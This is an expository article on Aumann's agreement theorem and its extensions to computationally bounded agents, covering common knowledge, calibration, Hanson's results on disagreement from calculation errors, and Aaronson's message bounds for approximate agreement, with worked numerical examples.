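# Agreement and Calibration Among Agents with Limited Computation

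## Agreement, calibration and limits on computing: the basic ideas

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann published a theorem about two people who reason perfectly with probabilities and who began with the same probabilities for everything. If each is fully aware of the other's opinion on some question, their opinions must be identical, even when they rest on quite different evidence. Economists and computer scientists have been working out the consequences of this result, known as Aumann's agreement theorem, ever since.

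The theorem assumes idealized people who calculate instantly and without error and can talk for as long as they like. A bounded agent, meaning one limited to a certain number of computing steps, samples or evaluations, may be unable to work out its own opinion exactly, let alone what somebody else's opinion implies about the evidence behind it. People and computer programs are both bounded agents, and much of the later research is about how far the theorem holds for them.

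We can also hold a bounded agent to a more modest standard, which forecasters call calibration. Its probabilities may differ from the ones perfect reasoning would give, but they should match how often things happen, so that events it calls 70% likely occur about 70% of the time.

### States, priors and knowledge

Theorists describe uncertainty with a list of possible states of the world. Each state specifies every relevant fact, including what each agent has observed. A small example has nine states, numbered 1 to 9, exactly one of which is true. A prior is a probability distribution over the states, held before seeing any evidence. If all the agents start from the same distribution, they have a common prior. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, both give each state a probability of 1/9.

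A knowledge partition represents what an agent learns. It divides the states into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart the states within a cell. Let Alice's cells be {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, and Bob's {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. If the true state is 1, Alice learns only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and Bob learns only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

A Bayesian agent discards the states that the evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. An event is a set of states, and the agent's posterior for an event is its probability after this rescaling. For the event {3,4}, Alice's posterior in the cell {1,2,3} is 1/3, because one of her three remaining states belongs to the event. Bob's is 2/4, or 1/2.

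Agents can also estimate quantities, such as next year's rainfall. An agent's conditional expectation of a quantity is the quantity's average over the states in her current cell, weighted by the prior. A posterior probability is the special case where the quantity is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

The last ingredient is common knowledge. An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. When the true state is 1, Alice and Bob both know that the state is not 9, but this is not common knowledge. Bob cannot rule out state 4. In state 4, Alice would have the cell {4,5,6} and could not rule out 5. In state 5, Bob would have the cell {5,6,7,8} and could not rule out 7. In state 7, Alice could not rule out 9. So Bob thinks it possible that Alice thinks it possible that Bob thinks it possible that Alice has not ruled out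 state 9.

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, used chains of this kind to define common knowledge. The definition builds a set that starts with the true state and repeatedly adds every state that either agent cannot tell apart from one already in the set, until the set stops growing. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains this entire set. In the example, the set grows to include all nine states, so at the outset the only event that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob is the trivial one containing every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* proves that this definition matches the endless "everyone knows that everyone knows". *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) gives an equivalent version, in which an event is common knowledge if it follows from some true event that is self-evident, meaning that everyone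 knows of it whenever it happens.

### Aumann's theorem and its proof

Suppose that Alice and Bob have a common prior, and that it is common knowledge between them that Alice's posterior for some event is p and Bob's is q. Then p = q.

For the proof, let M be the set that Aumann's procedure produces from the true state. Because M has stopped growing, it consists of whole cells of Alice's partition, with none cut in half, and equally of whole cells of Bob's. Alice's posterior is common knowledge, so it must equal p in every one of her cells inside M. In each of those cells, the probability that the cell is the true one and the event happens is therefore p times the probability of the cell. Adding up over her cells gives

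P(event and M) = p × P(M).

The same sum over Bob's cells gives

P(event and M) = q × P(M).

Since P(M) is not zero, p and q are equal.

The proof uses the common prior at the end, because the two lines can be compared only if P is the same distribution in both. The proof also requires perfect calculation. Alice's posterior has to be exactly the right average in every cell inside M, including cells she is not in.

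Aumann wrote that he published the observation "with some diffidence", since it is mathematically trivial once the framework is in place. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that when they came across the paper as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it or figure it out.

Aumann's theorem requires the agents' posteriors to be common knowledge, and it is not enough for each agent to know the other's. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, a, b, c and d. Alice's cells are {a,b} and {c,d}, Bob's are {a,b,c} and {d}, the event is {a,d}, and the true state is a. Alice's posterior is 1/2, and Bob knows this because it would be 1/2 in either of her cells. Bob's posterior is 1/3, and Alice knows this because a and b lie in the same cell of his. Their posteriors therefore differ even though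 each knows the other's. But Bob cannot rule out state c, in which Alice would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1, so the posteriors are not common knowledge and the theorem does not apply.

It would help if Bob told Alice his number, even though she already knows it. Once he announces 1/3, both rule out d, and each knows the other has done so. If Alice then repeats her 1/2, Bob learns that the state is not c, because in c she would now have said 0. He moves to 1/2 and they agree.

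### The standard protocol

Aumann illustrated this kind of exchange with coins. Two people have no idea how biased a coin is (a uniform prior over its bias), and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they share these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, they can't work this out from the posterior alone, since 1/3 might come from a single tail or from three tails and a head. Even so, Aumann remarked, if they kept announcing their revised posteriors, the process would continue until the posteriors were equal.

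John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved this in 1982 for any finite set of states. In their procedure, now known as the standard protocol, the agents take turns announcing their current expectations and update on what they hear, without exchanging evidence or arguments. When Alice announces a number, Bob works out in which states she would have announced it and removes every other state from his cell. He then announces his own expectation, and Alice updates in the same way.

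The process must end because announcements can split cells of the listener's partition only finitely many times. There are finitely many states, and cells that have split never rejoin, because the agents forget nothing. Once neither agent's announcement would split a cell of the other's partition, each agent's opinion is the same throughout the set M. The opinions are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

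In the nine-state example, with the event {3,4} and true state 1, the conversation takes four announcements.

| Step | Speaker | Speaker's cell | Announcement | States it rules out | States left in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | {1,2,3} | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | Bob | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | Alice | {1,2,3} | 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
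| 4 | Bob | {1,2,3} | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Alice's 1/3 at step 1 does not reveal which cell she is in, because she would have said the same in {4,5,6}. It rules out only states 7, 8 and 9, which Bob had already excluded, so his estimate stays at 1/2. Bob changes his estimate after Alice repeats 1/3 at step 3. After step 2 everyone knew that the state was between 1 and 4, so if it had been 4, Alice would have become certain of the event. Since she did not, Bob rules out state 4 and lowers his estimate to 1/3.

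*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a similar example and a general limit on the number of steps. The process converges in fewer steps than the total number of cells in the two partitions, which here means fewer than six.

Conversations can be longer and less orderly than this one. In their 2023 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct one in which the agents announce 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4 and then agree on 3/4. They had shown earlier that such a disagreement can last for any number of rounds before it suddenly ends. In another of their examples, the two agents say 1/4 four times in a row and then both move to 3/4, because each repetition ruled out some states. They also prove that any finite sequence of announcements could be the start of a conversation between perfect Bayesians, as long as no agent announces 0 or 1 and the other then disagrees. An observer who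 has only the transcript therefore cannot conclude from a long disagreement that either agent is irrational.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, of the times she gives an event probability p, the event happens a fraction p of the time. Suppose a weather forecaster has issued 100 daily forecasts of rain, with these results.

| Forecast | Days with this forecast | Days it rained | Observed frequency |
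|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 30% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 80% | 30 | 27 | 90% |

She is calibrated when she says 10% or 30%. When she says 80%, she is not confident enough.

A Bayesian expects to be calibrated, for a reason close to the proof of Aumann's theorem. The event has probability p in each cell where Alice would announce p, so it has probability p across all those cells together. Scott Aaronson states the general form in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005): an agent's expectation equals the average of the quantity over all the states in which she would hold that same expectation. In the nine-state example, before the conversation, Alice would say 1/3 in states 1 to 6, and two of those six are in the event {3,4}. Bob would say 1/2 in states 1 to 4, and two of those four are in the event.

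This holds on average under the agent's own prior. If the world produces states as often as the prior implies, a Bayesian who makes many independent forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. If her prior is wrong, she will still expect to be calibrated but won't be. For example, if the world only ever produced states 1 and 2, Alice would say 1/3 every time and the event would never happen.

The same averaging constrains what Bob says after Alice has spoken. Over the six states in which she says 1/3, his reply is 1/2 in four and 0 in two, which averages to 1/3. So somebody who has heard only Alice's announcement cannot predict whether Bob's reply will be higher or lower than hers. Alice also knows which cell she is in, so her expectation of Bob's reply can differ from her own estimate. In state 1 she estimates 1/3 but is certain that Bob will reply 1/2. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement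 Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) therefore goes too far in saying that your own expectation of your friend's next opinion should equal your current opinion.

Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. It rained on 40 of the 100 days in the table, so a forecaster who said 40% every day would have been perfectly calibrated but no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. One common measure of accuracy is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower scores are better. The constant forecaster scores 0.24, while the forecaster in the table scores about 0.13 despite being underconfident.

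Agents can be calibrated and agree with each other while their estimates are uninformative. Suppose Alice sees the result of one fair coin flip, Bob sees the result of another, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both say 1/2, and hearing the other's estimate gives neither a reason to change their own, yet they would know the answer if they pooled what they saw. This is a false consensus, meaning agreement on an estimate that the agents would abandon if they pooled all their information.

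Two harder questions need separate treatment. The first is how quickly a forecaster with limited computing power can become calibrated, and the second is whether calibration can replace perfect reasoning in a conversation.

### Messages, computing steps and data

The ideal theory does not account for the resources agents need to reach agreement. At least three are worth distinguishing, because a protocol can use little of one and a prohibitive amount of another.

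As *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) notes, the 1982 result guarantees agreement after a number of rounds of messages that depends on the number of states. If a state consists of n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ states. With n = 10,000, a figure that Aaronson uses, the number of states has 3,011 digits, so the guarantee is of little use. The field of communication complexity studies how many messages or bits agents must exchange to reach a goal, ignoring computing time. The goal is usually a correct answer, but *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that Aaronson asked only for agreement, correct or not. For a randomly chosen function of Alice's n bits and Bob's n bits, they would need to exchange roughly n bits to get within 1/10 of the right value, but Aaronson found that the number of messages needed for approximate agreement need not depend on n.

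The number of computing steps is a separate problem from the number of messages. Even in the nine-state example, Bob had to work out what Alice would have said in every state, and redo this as the conversation went on. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, he could not even write down the prior as a list. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* notes that finding the correct posterior might itself be computationally hard, in which case sending fewer messages would not help.

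Economists worried early on about agents who fail to draw every inference. Geanakoplos (1989) opens with a quotation from the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is that a dog did nothing in the night. Real people often miss the significance of such a clue, but an agent whose knowledge forms a partition never does. Geanakoplos found that agents can make some mistakes of this kind and still be unable to agree to disagree, if the mistakes meet certain conditions, one of which is that the agents never rule out the true state. These conditions restrict what agents conclude, but they don't limit how much computation agents can use to reach their conclusions.

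Finally, data means both observations of the world and the random samples that an agent draws to estimate something it cannot calculate. The ideal theory takes the agents' shared prior as given. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 suggests that a shared outlook might instead come from shared evidence. As *Change My View?* (2026) summarizes it, two Bayesians whose priors differ but are not dogmatic will converge on the same beliefs about future events if they observe the same complete and infinite sequence of evidence. (Roughly, a prior is dogmatic if it gives zero probability to something that the other agent considers possible.) Infinite evidence is a demanding requirement, and convergence in the limit does not determine how close the two agents' beliefs will be after a thousand observations.

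Researchers usually describe how such requirements grow and leave out the constants. In "big O" notation, O(1/ε²) means at most some fixed multiple of 1/ε², possibly plus a constant, where ε is the error that the agents will tolerate. For example, an agent that estimates a probability by random sampling needs O(1/ε²) samples to come within ε of the truth with 95% confidence, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many samples. Because the notation omits the multiple, 2/ε² and 2,000,000/ε² are both O(1/ε²), and a method whose requirements grow slowly can still be impractical.

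Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of", Θ means that both O and Ω hold, and a small o means "grows strictly more slowly than". Growth rates can differ enormously. At n = 10,000, n² is a hundred million steps, which a laptop can handle in moments, while 2ⁿ is the 3,011-digit number from before.

An O result is an upper bound on the resources needed, and a single method that achieves it is enough to prove it. A lower bound is a proof that no protocol in a stated class can use less than a given amount of a resource. Protocols outside that class may need less. For example, even if the standard protocol needs a great many messages in some situation, agents might still agree quickly by exchanging messages of another kind.

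### The dispute over common priors

Much of the criticism of Aumann's theorem is about its assumption of a common prior. The classic defense of this assumption comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued in the 1960s that differences in subjective probabilities should be traced entirely to differences in information, so two people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities.

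Aaronson extends the argument to the influences that shaped people's priors. If two people have different priors, something caused the difference, such as their friends or their kindergarten teachers. Their priors were the same before that influence took effect, so the apparent difference in priors is really a difference in experience. The same reasoning eventually reaches genes, and the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson were willing to take it that far. As Aaronson explains their view, being born as yourself rather than someone else is one more fact to condition on, and your prior should allow for the possibility that you are the other person.

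The usual reply is that Bayesian reasoning specifies how to update a prior but leaves the choice of prior to the individual, which many Bayesians consider an advantage. The argument from earlier influences also assumes that both people had the same prior at some early moment. There may be no such moment, since an embryo does not have a probability distribution over states of the world. Even if rationality did require a common prior, any two actual agents might not have one. The question is still open, and the Game Theory Society's *Special issue of Games and Economic Behavior*, which marks fifty years of the theorem and accepts papers until December 30, 2026, lists relaxations of the common prior among its invited topics.

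Aumann conceded that his result might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since some people respect each other's opinions and still "disagree heartily". But he did not think the evidence conclusive, because even people who respect each other's acumen may suspect each other of errors in calculating their posteriors. He had in mind the systematic biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had recently described. Two people could then share a prior and still disagree, each believing that the other had miscalculated.

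## Hanson: disagreement that comes from errors of calculation

Robin Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) considers two agents who share a prior but make mistakes when they calculate, a possibility Aumann had left open. Hanson proved that private information cannot fully explain open disagreement between such agents if they understand a few simple facts about their own errors. If they openly disagree about anything, they must also disagree about how large one agent's errors are on average, and private information about the world is irrelevant to that average.

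### Estimates and errors

A Bayesian wannabe is an agent that wants to make the estimates a perfect Bayesian would make with the same information, but lacks the computing power to do so. Hanson, in *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, his doctoral thesis, splits such an agent's estimate of any quantity into two parts:

estimate = exact Bayesian expectation + error.

The error can be any size and can differ from state to state, as long as it is the same in all states that the agent cannot tell apart. Hanson assumes nothing about how the agent calculates. Earlier models of limited agents either simulated one particular way of calculating or let agents know every theorem that a computer could prove in any finite time. A Bayesian wannabe can be much less capable than agents who know all those theorems. She might estimate two numbers and their sum, for example, and give three answers that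 don't add up.

An agent like this could say anything, so Hanson needs to assume something about how she views her own errors. Suppose Alice found out that her estimates were 10 too high on average. She could subtract 10 from each of them and expect to do better. Hanson proves that such an adjustment minimizes her expected squared error when it brings her average error to zero. (The average is over a set of possible states, weighted by the prior.) So if Alice wants to be accurate and sees no way to improve, she should estimate that her average error is zero. Hanson calls this self-respect. Alice may be wrong, since she cannot calculate her average error exactly either.

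### The argument

The simplest version assumes that the agents are certain of what they know about each other. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's estimate of some quantity is higher than Bob's by at least d. Let M be the set of states that this common knowledge leaves open. As in Aumann's proof, M consists of whole cells of both partitions, so each agent's exact expectations average out over M to the average of the quantity itself. The gap between the agents' actual estimates must therefore come from their errors:

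Alice's average error − Bob's average error ≥ d.

Hanson's other assumption, which he calls savvy, is that Alice keeps her beliefs consistent with this inequality. She puts her own average error at zero, so she must conclude that Bob's is −d or lower. Bob also has self-respect, so he puts his own average error at zero. They therefore disagree about Bob's average error by at least d, which is as much as they disagreed about the original quantity.

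Hanson calls Bob's average error state-independent. It is an average over all the states in M, so it is the same whichever state is true. Calculating it would require the prior and a description of how Bob makes his estimates, and knowing which state is true would not help.

Hanson compares this with a dispute about the value of a gold coin. Two agents agree on the coin's height, its radius and the price of gold, but they use different approximations of π. If one used 3.14 and the other 22/7, they would differ by about 91 cents on a coin worth $1,000. Both have the same information, and no fact about the coin would settle the dispute.

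### An example with a leaking roof

Suppose Alice and Bob are estimating the cost of repairing a roof. The basic job costs $10,000, damaged tiles add $10,000 and rotten timbers add another $10,000. Under their common prior, each problem has probability 1/2, independently of the other. Alice has inspected only the tiles, and Bob only the timbers. If Alice found the tiles undamaged, her exact expectation would be $15,000, because there is still a 1/2 chance that rotten timbers will add $10,000 to the basic cost.

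These sums are easy, but suppose that Alice and Bob cannot do them and use rules of thumb instead. Alice's rule always gives $30,000, and Bob's always gives $20,000. The table shows their errors in thousands of dollars.

| Tiles | Timbers | True cost | Alice's exact expectation | Alice's error | Bob's exact expectation | Bob's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 10 | 15 | +15 | 15 | +5 |
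| Sound | Rotten | 20 | 15 | +15 | 25 | −5 |
| Damaged | Sound | 20 | 25 | +5 | 15 | +5 |
| Damaged | Rotten | 30 | 25 | +5 | 25 | −5 |
| Average | | 20 | 20 | +10 | 20 | 0 |

Alice believes her average error is zero, so she concludes Bob is $10,000 too low on average. Bob believes he is right on average, and in this case he is. Somebody who had never seen the house could have confirmed this from the prior and Bob's rule.

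Alice and Bob have different information, and in two of the four states it gives them different exact expectations. But Alice's is higher in one of those states and Bob's in the other, so the differences cancel. Differing information can therefore explain why Alice's estimate is sometimes higher than Bob's, but not why both of them know that it always is. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, state the contrapositive of the theorem: if Bayesian wannabes make a few simple calculations and would not agree to disagree about a state-independent quantity, they cannot agree to disagree about any matter of fact.

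### What the result depends on

The common prior is as essential here as in Aumann's theorem. Cowen and Hanson concede that agents with different priors can easily disagree, whatever information they have.

The agents do not have to be certain that they disagree. Let p be the probability that an open disagreement is real when an agent believes in it (the lower figure, if the two agents differ), and let R be the range of values that the quantity can take. With exact self-respect and savvy, Hanson's bound on their disagreement about average error is

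p × d − 2(1 − p) × R.

In the roof example, d is $10,000 and R is $20,000. If p is 99%, the agents must disagree about Bob's average error by at least $9,500. This guaranteed minimum falls to $5,000 if p is 90% and to zero if p is 80%. Lapses in self-respect or savvy also lower it.

Self-respect is probably the easier of the two assumptions for real people to meet. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleagues. Savvy is harder to meet, because a bounded agent could fail to notice that its beliefs contradict each other. For example, Alice might believe that neither she nor Bob is biased and also that her estimate is always $10,000 higher than his. Hanson accepts that a disagreement could persist because an agent lacks savvy, or because one agent is unsure whether the other understands the argument.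 He allows that this uncertainty is a kind of differing information.

Hanson also uses "information" more narrowly than it is used in everyday speech. In his framework, information rules out states, so it has no bearing on a number that is the same in every state. But an agent who cannot calculate Bob's average error might still estimate it from experience. If Alice knew that nearly all of Bob's last fifty quotes had been too low, she would have good reason to think that he underestimates, and most people would call that information. *For Bayesian Wannabes* partly answers this objection, because it concludes that the agents also agree that one agent's estimate of the average error is the same in every state. The other agent's estimate might still draw on private experience. In the mailing-list post *Re: Opinions as Evidence*, Hanson (1997) announced a draft titled "Disagreements are about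 Computation, Not Information", a claim that is harder to defend than the question in the published title.

### Should the agents agree?

The theorem identifies the source of the disagreement but does not imply that anyone must give it up. Hanson thinks two agents could know that they use different approximations of π without either being tempted to switch, though he is not sure that this would be fully rational. He suspects that both could gain if one paid the other to adopt a value between theirs, but leaves open whether anyone can make that idea precise.

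Cowen and Hanson give a more direct argument for compromise. A person's estimate depends partly on her mental context, which includes accidents such as her recent thoughts and her style of analysis. If she does not know which context is the most reliable, she should prefer an average of the estimates from many contexts. She then has a reason to listen to other people even if they have no evidence that she lacks, because their opinions were formed in other contexts.

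The roof example supports this up to a point. With costs in thousands of dollars, Alice's rule has an average squared error of 150 and Bob's has 50. Picking one of the rules at random gives an expected squared error of 100, while always using the midpoint of $25,000 gives 75. The midpoint is therefore a good choice for an outsider who cannot tell which rule is better. Bob would do worse with the midpoint than with his own rule, and Alice and Bob each think their own rule is the better one.

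Alice and Bob could do better than a simple average if they knew the typical size of each other's errors. *A Model Disagreement*, a later blog post, describes two Bayesian wannabes who take turns seeing a new clue and reporting an estimate, knowing that they make mistakes. The usual statistical rule for combining unbiased, independent estimates gives more weight to the more precise one. If Bob's errors were typically half the size of Alice's, his estimate would get four times the weight. But Alice and Bob would first have to agree on the size of their errors, which is close to what they were arguing about.

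Agreement would not necessarily make them well informed, either. If Alice accepted that she was $10,000 too high and corrected for it, both would say $20,000 in every state and have an average error of zero. This would be a false consensus, because they would know the exact cost if they told each other about the tiles and the timbers. Aaronson sets bounded agents a stricter test than agreement, which they pass only if nobody can distinguish their conversation from one between perfect Bayesians.

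### Different simplifications of the same data

Hanson's agents all aim for the exact Bayesian answer. Other agents might use a simpler model of the world because a complicated one takes too much effort. Haghtalab, Jackson and Procaccia (2021), in *Belief polarization in a complex world*, model agents who learn from examples, each pairing some circumstances with a yes-or-no outcome. Each agent chooses the prediction rule that minimizes the share of examples it gets wrong plus a penalty for its complexity. If ten factors matter about equally and a person can keep track of only seven, two people may choose different sets of seven.

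Haghtalab and colleagues use an artificial world with d factors in their proof. In each case exactly one factor is active, and it points to the right answer, yes or no. All 2d cases are equally likely. A rule gives the right answer when it tracks the active factor and otherwise defaults to yes, which is wrong half the time. Tracking one more factor therefore corrects the answer in 1/(2d) of all cases, which is exactly the penalty the proof assigns for tracking it.

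Because the benefits and drawbacks of tracking a factor are so finely balanced, chance decides which factors an agent tracks. A factor is worth tracking only if the cases where it points to "no" are at least as common in the agent's sample as in the world. If ties break in the right way, two agents with separate samples will differ on any given factor at least half the time. On average, then, they differ on at least d/2 factors. Since they cannot differ on more than d, there is at least a 1/4 chance that they differ on more than d/3. When they do, they give opposite answers in more than 1/6 of all cases. This holds for samples of any size, even though both agents learn from the same source and a correct rule would fit all the data.

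The exact balance is contrived. For more general costs, Haghtalab and colleagues prove that with d factors, where d is at least three, there is a probability of at least 5/12 that the agents give opposite answers in at least 1/(2d) of cases. With ten factors, this guaranteed minimum is only 5% of cases. They also cite work by the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess on the American Housing Survey, where a standard method that penalizes complexity selects very different variables from different random samples. This shows that the choice of variables is unstable in real data, but not that the resulting predictions conflict.

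The yes-or-no form of these agents' beliefs also matters. In a second model, Alice and Bob start with opposite answers to some questions and then learn from almost the same mixture of examples. If 50.001% of Alice's examples come from her own side and 50.001% of Bob's come from his, the best yes-or-no rule for each is still the one they started with. If they had reported the frequencies they saw instead, their numbers would have been almost identical.

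Unlike Hanson's agents, these agents never hear each other's answers. In the artificial world, a conversation would help a great deal, because a rule gives the answer "no" only when it tracks the active factor. A "no" is therefore always right, and an agent who understood this would defer to it. Two rules that track the same number of factors are wrong equally often, so the agents could be equally accurate, agree about each other's average error, and still give opposite answers in particular cases.

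Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a slight change in the mix of examples can always bring the agents' rules close together without any conversation. The change has to break the ties between rules that are about equally good, for instance by showing everybody a few more cases in which certain factors matter. Their upper bound on the number of examples needed grows 16-fold each time the remaining disagreement is halved. Whoever chooses the examples must also know which rules the agents can form, how strongly they penalize complexity, and which rules are close to the best. Because the change steers everyone toward a simpler rule, the agents give up some accuracy in return for agreement.

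## Aaronson: how many messages agreement takes

Hanson's theorem identifies the source of a disagreement but gives the agents no procedure for ending it. The standard protocol does, but the 1982 proof allows it to run for longer than anyone has time to talk. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, came across Aumann's theorem on Hanson's website in about 2003 and suspected that even honest and rational people disagree because reaching agreement takes too long. Aaronson (2004), in *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, proves that two people can agree approximately without exchanging nearly everything they know, although he recalls first conjecturing that they might have to.

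### The bound

Suppose two agents are estimating a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of rain. They (ε, δ)-agree if their estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, according to their common prior. Aaronson proved that the standard protocol brings them to this point after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, this is 1/(0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000 messages. Halving δ doubles the number, and halving ε quadruples it. The number of possible states does not appear in the formula, and neither does the amount that the agents know. Two people who have read ten books each have the same limit as two people who have read ten thousand.

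The tolerance for error is essential, because if Alice and Bob each know n bits and want to agree exactly, they must exchange all 2n in the worst case. Aaronson considers approximate agreement the more fundamental idea. He thinks the world would be remarkably different if any two people could talk for an hour about the probability that unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimeters by 2100, and end up with estimates within 1/4 of each other at least three times out of four. By his formula, this would take at most 64 messages.

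The guarantee is also relative to the prior. Before the conversation, both agents assign probability at least 1 − δ to reaching agreement, but the true state may be one their prior treats as very unlikely. Aaronson conjectures that for some quantities, every protocol needs a number of bits proportional to n to bring the agents within ε in all states.

### Why the bound holds

The proof tracks the expected square of the agents' estimates, averaged over all the states according to the prior.

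The argument starts from the averaging property of Bayesian estimates, which is that Bob's new estimate, averaged over all the states in which Alice would announce the same number, equals that number. Similarly, an agent's expected future estimate always equals her present one, because if she expected to raise it later, she should have raised it already.

The next step is a fact about squares. If some numbers vary around an average, the average of their squares is larger than the square of their average, and the difference is the average squared deviation. For example, 0.2 and 0.4 average 0.3, and their squares average 0.10, which is 0.3² plus 0.1². Now let a be Alice's announcement and b be Bob's estimate after hearing it. Since b varies around a,

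expected b² = expected a² + expected (b − a)².

If the agents do not (ε, δ)-agree, the gap between a and b is larger than ε with probability greater than δ, so the last term is greater than δε². Bob announces b next, and the same equation applies to Alice's new estimate. Every message after which the agents still do not (ε, δ)-agree therefore raises the expected square by more than δε². The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the expected square cannot exceed 1, and there are fewer than 1/(δε²) such messages.

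The nine-state example shows the steps. The event was {3,4}, and the averages below cover all nine states.

| Message | Expected square of speaker's estimate | Expected square of listener's new estimate | Expected squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's first | 2/27 | 3/27 | 1/27 |
| Bob's first | 3/27 | 4/27 | 1/27 |
| Alice's second | 4/27 | 4/27 | 0 |

The limit of 1 is higher than necessary. The expected square starts at no less than the square of the quantity's average and never exceeds the expected square of the quantity itself. The total rise is therefore at most the quantity's variance, which is no more than 1/4 for a quantity between 0 and 1. This cuts the bound from 1,000 messages to 250. Aaronson said in a video interview, *An Evening With The Philosophical Muser #9*, that he would expect far fewer than a thousand in practice.

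The argument uses little more than averaging, and *Tractable Agreement Protocols* obtains the same kind of bound for agents who need not be Bayesian. Aaronson's argument does not bound the computation needed for each message, which can be enormous.

### How ideal conversation differs from human conversation

Aaronson illustrates the averaging property with a discussion between Alice and Bob about whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob puts the chance at 5%, and Alice then puts it at 90%. If they were ordinary people, she might hope that Bob would go up to 10% or 15% out of respect for her judgment. If they were ideal Bayesians, Aaronson writes, she should expect him to go up to 90% on average, though he might say 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. Alice had already heard Bob's 5% when she gave her number, so Bob can infer that her evidence is strong enough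 to outweigh the evidence behind his.

Strictly speaking, an eavesdropper who knows only the prior and the conversation should expect 90%. Alice's own expectation can differ, as it did in the nine-state example, because she may know more than she has revealed through her number. The proof of the bound uses only the eavesdropper's expectation, so Aaronson's slip does not affect it.

In the interview, Aaronson contrasts this with how people argue. If one person starts at 20% and another at 80%, they may become more polarized, and at best they tend to move gradually closer, perhaps to 30% and 70%. An ideal Bayesian's estimate instead follows a random walk, a path whose next step nobody can predict from the previous ones. He compares it to a stock price, which should already have risen if everyone could foresee the rise. He says the only real conversations he has had that come close are arguments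 about mathematics at a blackboard, where two people may find after five minutes that they have swapped sides.

In a random walk of this kind, the average of an agent's possible next opinions has to equal her current one. Aaronson suggests at one point in the interview that up and down are equally likely, but they need not be. An agent at 20% could have a 95% chance of moving to 21% and a 5% chance of falling to 1%, because the average is still 20%. A Bayesian can therefore be fairly sure which way her opinion will move, provided that it would move much further if she turned out to be wrong.

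Ideal agents also need to know a great deal about each other. To learn anything from Alice's 90%, Bob has to know in which states of the world she would have said it. Aaronson adopts the usual answer that a state of the world includes what is in everybody's head, so the list of states specifies what Alice would know in each one. But if Alice and Bob can each store n bits, they would seem to need more than n bits to reason about the possible contents of their own heads. Aaronson leaves this puzzle unresolved. He suggests that only a small part of anyone's knowledge bears on a given topic, which would leave room for thinking about what the other person knows.

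In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a blog post from June 2026, Aaronson responded to a reader who asked whether two people could simply follow the steps of the protocol. He said they could try, but it is guaranteed to work only if they share a prior and are perfectly honest and rational, and if all this is common knowledge. A shared prior is easier to achieve with cards than with politics. Another reader, Olli Järviniemi, has designed a cooperative game for two players with an ordinary deck, and his website scores the players against a pair of ideal Bayesians.

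### Knowing when to stop

The theorem guarantees that the agents will (ε, δ)-agree at some point within 1/(δε²) messages, but they may not stay in agreement. Aaronson notes that in some perverse cases, agents nearly agree for a long time and then disagree violently.

If Alice tells Bob that they now agree and can stop, she also reveals something about what she knows, and he may no longer agree with her. In his 2004 talk, Aaronson avoided this problem by having the agents choose a stopping time at random from the first 1/(δε²) messages before they begin. The expected squared gaps over the whole conversation add up to at most 1, so the probability of a gap larger than ε at the chosen time is at most δ.

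Some agents may want an agreement that further talk would never change, which Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) call lasting agreement in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*. Their agents must agree on the best action to take instead of on an estimate, so the agreement is lasting once continuing the protocol would never change that action. In some of the situations they construct, the number of rounds this takes grows in proportion to the number of possible observations. With a million possible observations, Alice could describe hers completely in 20 bits, so the protocol would be very slow by comparison.

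### Messages of two bits

Aaronson shows that the agents can agree after few messages even when each message is short. An expectation is a real number, which might take infinitely many digits to write out, so he gives a version of the protocol in which every message is one of three words.

This version uses an imaginary observer, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private information. Alice and Bob can both calculate Charlie's estimate, because it depends only on the prior and their messages. On her turn, Alice says "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. Bob does the same on his turn. Each message can be encoded in two bits.

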